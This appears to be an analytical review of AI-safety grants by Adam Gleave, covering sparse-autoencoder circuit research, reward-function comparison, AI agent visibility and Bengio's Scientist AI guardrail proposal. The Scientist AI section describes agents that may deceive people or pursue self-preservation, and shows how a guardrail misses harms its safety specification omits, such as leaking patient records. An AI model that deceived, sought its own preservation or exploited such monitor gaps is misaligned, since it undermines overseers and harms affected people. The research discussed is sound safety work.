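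His reply points to a weakness in the experiment, that gender is too easy to spot. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on which Rager and Marks gave feedback, reports that removing only the 10 features closest to the input words gets Pythia to 85.6%, nearly as good as removing all 55. Even without the autoencoder, deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and training a new classifier on an early layer gave 93.7%, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. The post attributes this to the dataset rather than the method, and mentions promising results on more complex data. It also notes that nobody seemed to have tried SHIFT on concepts that matter for safety, such as flattery and correctness. So although the original experiment is good evidence that SHIFT can work, it is only weak evidence that the method is needed.

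### Later work and the case for neurons

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper by Marks and colleagues for 2025. Rager calls it a spotlight that "informed work across the field", but the conference site lists it as an oral presentation, normally the higher honour.

The paper has influenced later work. SAEBench, a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, includes one adapted from SHIFT, which *Aligned Training (2026)* used to evaluate a new training method. A 2026 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, has a section on feature circuits. Lovis Heindrich also adopted the approach in a later Manifund project, but ended up testing how well features generalise instead of looking for circuits.

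Other researchers have found problems with the autoencoders themselves. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows in toy models that when two features are correlated, an autoencoder can mix part of one into the other. This is a problem for a method meant to separate correlated concepts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that in some models a single direction accounts for up to 99.9% of the variance in activations. Autoencoders represent that direction with different features in each training run, and on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run. Removing the direction before training raised the share of matching features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, so this problem seems largely fixable.

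The circuit method also had a negative result in an attempt to explain five predictions by GPT-2 small, an older language model. The most important feature matched the predicted word in only two cases, and the features feeding into it explained little.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged the project's premise most directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They reran the grammar test on Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model, and found that circuits of neurons can be as small and faithful as circuits of features. Earlier work had treated the outputs of each layer's processing block as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the units inside the block, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating effects closed the remaining gap with feature circuits. About 200 neurons then gave near-perfect results. Marks gave feedback on a draft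 of the paper.

Li and Subramani's results in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) are compatible with Arora and colleagues' result. On Gemma-2-2B, their feature circuits had an average of 226 features and their neuron circuits 2,242 neurons, but removing either did similar damage to the task. The neuron circuits were larger because they built both kinds from the top 10% of candidate units, and there were many more candidate neurons. The comparison does not show that removing a smaller set of neurons would have done less damage.

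Li and Subramani also found that circuits of either kind vary a lot between examples of the same task. In one task, the model had to identify which of two people receives an object. Its accuracy stayed at 100% after the removal of the 256 features shared by at least half the examples, probably because those features encoded the sentence template rather than the answer.

The answer to Rager's question is therefore mixed. Features no longer have a clear advantage in finding small circuits. They may still be easier to understand, since Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily. Marks has since agreed that sparse autoencoders are a useful way to make partial sense of activations, comparable to clustering, and not a way to discover the "true" directions a model uses. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*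 makes the best remaining case for SHIFT. It argues that interpretability is unlikely to beat ordinary training when good data is available, but may help when the data or people's ability to judge it is limited.

### What the stipend paid for

Manifund regrants supported Rager, the paper's second author, according to its acknowledgements. The other five authors had support from elsewhere, including Open Philanthropy grants for Marks, Bau and Yonatan Belinkov. Marks and Aaron Mueller were the corresponding authors, and the project had preliminary results before Gleave paid anything. The paper would probably have appeared without the grant, though perhaps later or with less in it.

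Gleave's belief that nobody else was working on the idea was also true only briefly. Arora and colleagues cite two other teams that published methods in 2024 for building circuits from learned features. The $25,000 most plausibly paid for a few months of Rager's time on a strong team and helped the team publish early, which is still a good return on a junior researcher's stipend.

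## Travel, relocation and career grants to individuals, 2024

Apart from $50,000 for Timaeus, all of Gleave's 2024 regrants went to individuals. He paid for two conference trips and a move to Canada, and he compensated the co-founder of an advocacy organisation that never got going. The four grants totalled $52,102, three-quarters of which went to the co-founder.

### A paper on comparing reward functions

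In the spring Gleave gave $1,500 to Joar Skalse, a doctoral student at Oxford, to present a paper at ICLR in Vienna. In his proposal, *Travel funding for International Conference on Learning Representations*, Skalse asked for money for a ticket, a flight, a week's accommodation and food, because his lab had no money for travel.

The paper *STARC* is about reward functions, which score an AI system's behaviour during training. People often cannot write down the reward they want, so researchers have systems learn one from human choices. They then need to know how far the learned function is from the intended one, but comparing the scores directly can mislead them. If one function gives a delivery robot 1 point per parcel and another gives 2, the scores differ but the best behaviour is the same. A third function could match the first almost everywhere but add a huge bonus for one rare shortcut,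 and a robot trained on it could behave very differently.

Skalse and his co-authors first remove differences between the two functions that cannot affect which behaviour scores better, then scale both to the same size and measure the distance between them. They proved that this distance sets upper and lower bounds on how much a system can lose in the worst case by optimising one function when its designers wanted the other. The worst-case loss is therefore small exactly when the distance is small.

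Gleave knew the problem well because he had proposed an earlier measure of the distance between reward functions in 2020. He called *STARC* a good paper but "very theoretical in nature", and doubted that it would improve safety in practice. His doubt is reasonable because researchers can calculate the distance only when they know both functions. The measure is therefore useful for testing reward-learning methods in the laboratory, but it can't be used to check a system whose intended reward nobody can write down.

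Gleave set the amount by asking Skalse for an estimate, checking it and adding his own figure for food and sundries. He disclosed that he had supervised Skalse on a related project and that Skalse was working as a FAR.AI contractor on a separate one. Austin Chen approved the grant and apologized for the delay. He had been waiting for Skalse to create an account, then did not notice when Skalse created one.

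### A trip to Rio de Janeiro

Max Kaufmann received the next grant, $1,650 for travel to FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, held in Rio de Janeiro in June. The trip was probably connected with *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024), a paper he wrote with eleven other people. The paper discusses how society could find out where AI agents are at work and who is using them. It assesses identifiers that mark an agent as an agent, live monitoring, and logs of what agents do.

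Gleave thought the trip was a cheap way for a promising early-career researcher to meet people and get feedback, and for safety research to reach a relevant audience. The first benefit is more convincing, since the paper has twelve authors and another of them could present it.

He added that an employer should usually pay for this kind of travel, but that "bureaucratic issues" had ruled this out. The rule makes sense because a donor who pays for a trip the employer would have covered only saves the employer money. If Kaufmann's employer could not pay, he may have been able to go only because of the grant. Skalse was working for Gleave's own organisation, so under the same rule it might have been expected to pay for the Vienna trip, although a contractor on an unrelated project has a weak claim to travel money.

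Later that year, Kaufmann's *Red-teaming AI systems in government* (2024) described what the UK's AI Safety Institute had learned from more than 16 evaluations of advanced AI systems, including tests of OpenAI's o1 before its release. If he already worked there in June, civil service travel rules could explain the bureaucratic issues, but this is a guess.

### Six person-months in Montreal

Around September 2024 Gleave gave $10,000 to Damiano Fornasiere and Pietro Greiner, who were about to join Yoshua Bengio's safety team at the Mila research institute in Montreal, Fornasiere as a postdoctoral researcher and Greiner as a PhD student. They wanted to arrive a few months early, while they waited for their visas. They wrote in *Relocating to Montreal to work full time on AI safety* that they could not rent a flat during that time, so their accommodation would cost more.

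Fornasiere and Greiner's application was very short. Under track record they named Bengio as their supervisor, and under likely causes of failure they wrote "N.A." But Evan Hubinger had already given them $60,000 through Manifund for a project on agency and disempowerment, and they reported spending three periods in London working on it with researchers at Google DeepMind. Gleave wrote that the applicants had relevant experience and that he expected them to do the work well.

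He called the grant "very leveraged" because working in person matters when people start on a new research agenda. It covered two people for three months at about $1,670 per person per month, far below the $6,000 to $9,000 a month that Gleave had used as the going rate for a junior independent researcher when he funded Can Rager.

The comparison overstates the grant's value, because the two could have worked for Bengio remotely during the wait. Fornasiere had co-written a paper with Bengio's team before he moved. On that view, the $10,000 paid only for the advantage of working in person. If being in Montreal made them 25% more productive, the grant bought one and a half extra person-months at about $6,670 each, which is an ordinary price. It was cheaper than the going rate only if the productivity gain was more than about 19–28%. A gain that large seems plausible for newcomers to a team,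 and Greiner had no salary at the time, so he might have had to spend those months earning money elsewhere.

### Scientist AI and the safety specification

Gleave's main reservation was about the research they would do. Bengio's group was developing the theory for what it now calls Scientist AI. The group published the full proposal in 2025 as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Mila lists on its *Damiano Fornasiere* page. The paper warns that AI agents, which plan and act for themselves, may deceive people or pursue goals that nobody gave them, such as self-preservation. It proposes a system that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part generates theories that could account for the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both include estimates of uncertainty.

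Such a system could help human scientists, and it could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance of harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The difficulty is that several theories may fit the evidence and disagree about the danger. The team's earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looks for a theory that is both cautious and plausible. In the simplest version, the guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and then adopts the prediction of the theory with the highest product. With three invented theories:

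| Theory | Probability that it is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

Theory B has the highest product, so the guardrail treats the risk as 20%. Averaging over the theories would give 2.8%. With a 5% limit, the cautious rule would block the action, while the average would allow it.

The rule is safe whenever the true theory is the most probable one. This should happen once there is enough data, provided the system considers the true theory at all. Another theory can then match or exceed the true theory's product only by predicting at least as much harm. The guardrail may therefore overestimate the risk but will not underestimate it.

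Gleave found this "theoretically neat" but felt that it hid the hard parts of the problem, for example in the safety specification, which defines what counts as harm. The paper takes that definition as given. Suppose the specification for an AI agent in a hospital covers injuries to patients but not leaks of their records. Every theory then assigns no risk to publishing the records, so even the most cautious choice between theories won't block it. Gleave was also unconvinced that the more ambitious versions of the agenda were feasible.

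He funded the move anyway because enough people were excited about the direction that he was willing to support cheap exploratory work that might refine it. This was also part of his reasoning for the first grant on singular learning theory. Other people's enthusiasm is weaker evidence here, since some of it may reflect Bengio's reputation. But the grant was small, and the two researchers could use what they learned in other projects.

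*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Fornasiere and others, comes closest to an answer. It describes a predictor that learns from statements in ordinary language, labelled to separate facts from things people say. For example, "the builder said that the bridge is safe" is different evidence from "the bridge is safe", because it may mostly be evidence of what the builder wants. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its predictions, so it should have no incentive to slant its answers to bring about an outcome.

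The paper includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, which would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such predictors are rare among those training could produce and that nothing in training directly pushes towards them.

This partly answers Gleave's objection. A predictor that understands ordinary language could judge whether an action is "harmful" without a formal definition, much as a person would. But people must still decide which harms the guardrail should check for and how much risk is acceptable, and what the predictor counts as harm has to match what people mean by the word. The proof is mainly about whether the predictor will be honest, which is a different problem. It also does not stop anyone from building the predictor into an agent.

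Fornasiere is now a senior research scientist at LawZero, a research institute that Bengio founded. He previously held the same role at Mila, and finished his doctorate at the University of Barcelona in 2025. He worked on the mathematics of Scientist AI and has more recently studied situational awareness, the information language models have about themselves and their circumstances. One of his papers at Mila found that a simple probe of a model's internal activity can estimate the length of its answer before it starts writing. He also mentors newcomers to AI safety research. Greiner co-wrote the 2025 Scientist AI proposal and has a smaller public profile. Both men already had places at Mila when they applied, so the grant can be credited only with letting them start earlier.

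### Paying for an organisation that failed

The largest of the four grants, $38,952, went to Alex Lintz, an AI governance researcher who had helped start several organisations, including the AI Safety Communications Centre. From December 2023 he worked on setting up an advocacy group provisionally named AI Watch. His funding ran out at the end of that month, and he continued without pay. In late March his co-founder moved to a different project, and Lintz dropped the idea.

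In May another funder recommended a grant for Lintz, but restrictions on how its legal entity could pay individuals got in the way. He then asked for the same sum on Manifund, which describes the grant as "mostly retroactive". The rest was to support him while he applied for jobs, looked for collaborators, helped start a forum on AI governance, and wrote up lessons from AI Watch and past campaigns such as the one for seat belts.

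Lintz did not publish a breakdown of the $38,952. It comes to almost $13,000 a month over the three unpaid months of work on AI Watch, or about $3,500 a month from January to November, the last month his application mentions. He had temporary work for part of that longer period. Gleave had compared several salaries before he gave Matthew Farrugia-Roberts $10,530, but he did not discuss the size of Lintz's much larger grant. He may have relied on the first funder's judgement.

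Gleave explained that he was paying for past work because Lintz had a good record and had taken a career risk, and because failures are normal in entrepreneurship. He was "excited for Alex to have more shots on goal". He would not generally fund this kind of work after the fact. He wanted people to save enough to live on, or find funding, before they started an organisation. He made an exception because Lintz had "a good-faith reason to expect" the money and had lost it for somewhat arbitrary reasons outside his control.

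Retroactive funding usually rewards success, which gives people a reason to do good work. Manifund compared part of its programme to "retroactive funding for past good work" in *manifund 2025 regrants*. Paying the founder of a failed organisation is closer to insurance and has different effects.

One argument for such insurance is that too few people will start advocacy groups without it. An unpaid founder bears most of the loss if the group fails, while other people get most of the benefits if it succeeds. Gleave's advice to build up savings first also favours founders who are already well off. But insurance is most attractive to people whose plans no funder would support in advance. A refusal is often a sign that a plan is weak, and a founder who expects a rescue can ignore it. The rescue is also likely to go to people who know a regrantor.

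Gleave's exception avoids much of this problem because it covers only a founder who had good reason to expect a grant and then lost it to an administrative obstacle, which is hard to arrange on purpose. If funders refused to pay in such cases, people would learn not to act on a funder's word until the money arrives. That would be harmful in a field where funding decisions can be slow. At least one AI safety project has run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide.

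The dates only partly support this argument. The other funder made its recommendation in May, about two months after AI Watch ended, so it cannot be what persuaded Lintz to keep working without pay. He may have been encouraged earlier, and Gleave wrote that he had heard the specifics of the case. The argument is stronger for the months after May, when Lintz could reasonably plan around the promised money.

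It is also unclear why a second donor was needed. Manifund exists partly to pass charitable money to individuals, so the first funder could perhaps have paid Lintz through it. Chen seems to have asked about a possible obstacle to this. Lintz doubted that this had been the problem but said he would ask the funder. He received the full amount and withdrew it within about a month.

Lintz has continued to work on strategy, and IAPS's *Alex Lintz* page lists him as an affiliate of the think tank and an independent researcher. In early 2025 he argued publicly that faster AI progress and the new Trump administration had made many existing plans for AI governance obsolete. His list of what people should do instead began with communications work, especially work aimed at the general public or right-leaning elites. He thought the AI safety community had still not explained its worries to a wide audience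 and first needed to settle which policies it wanted the public to support.
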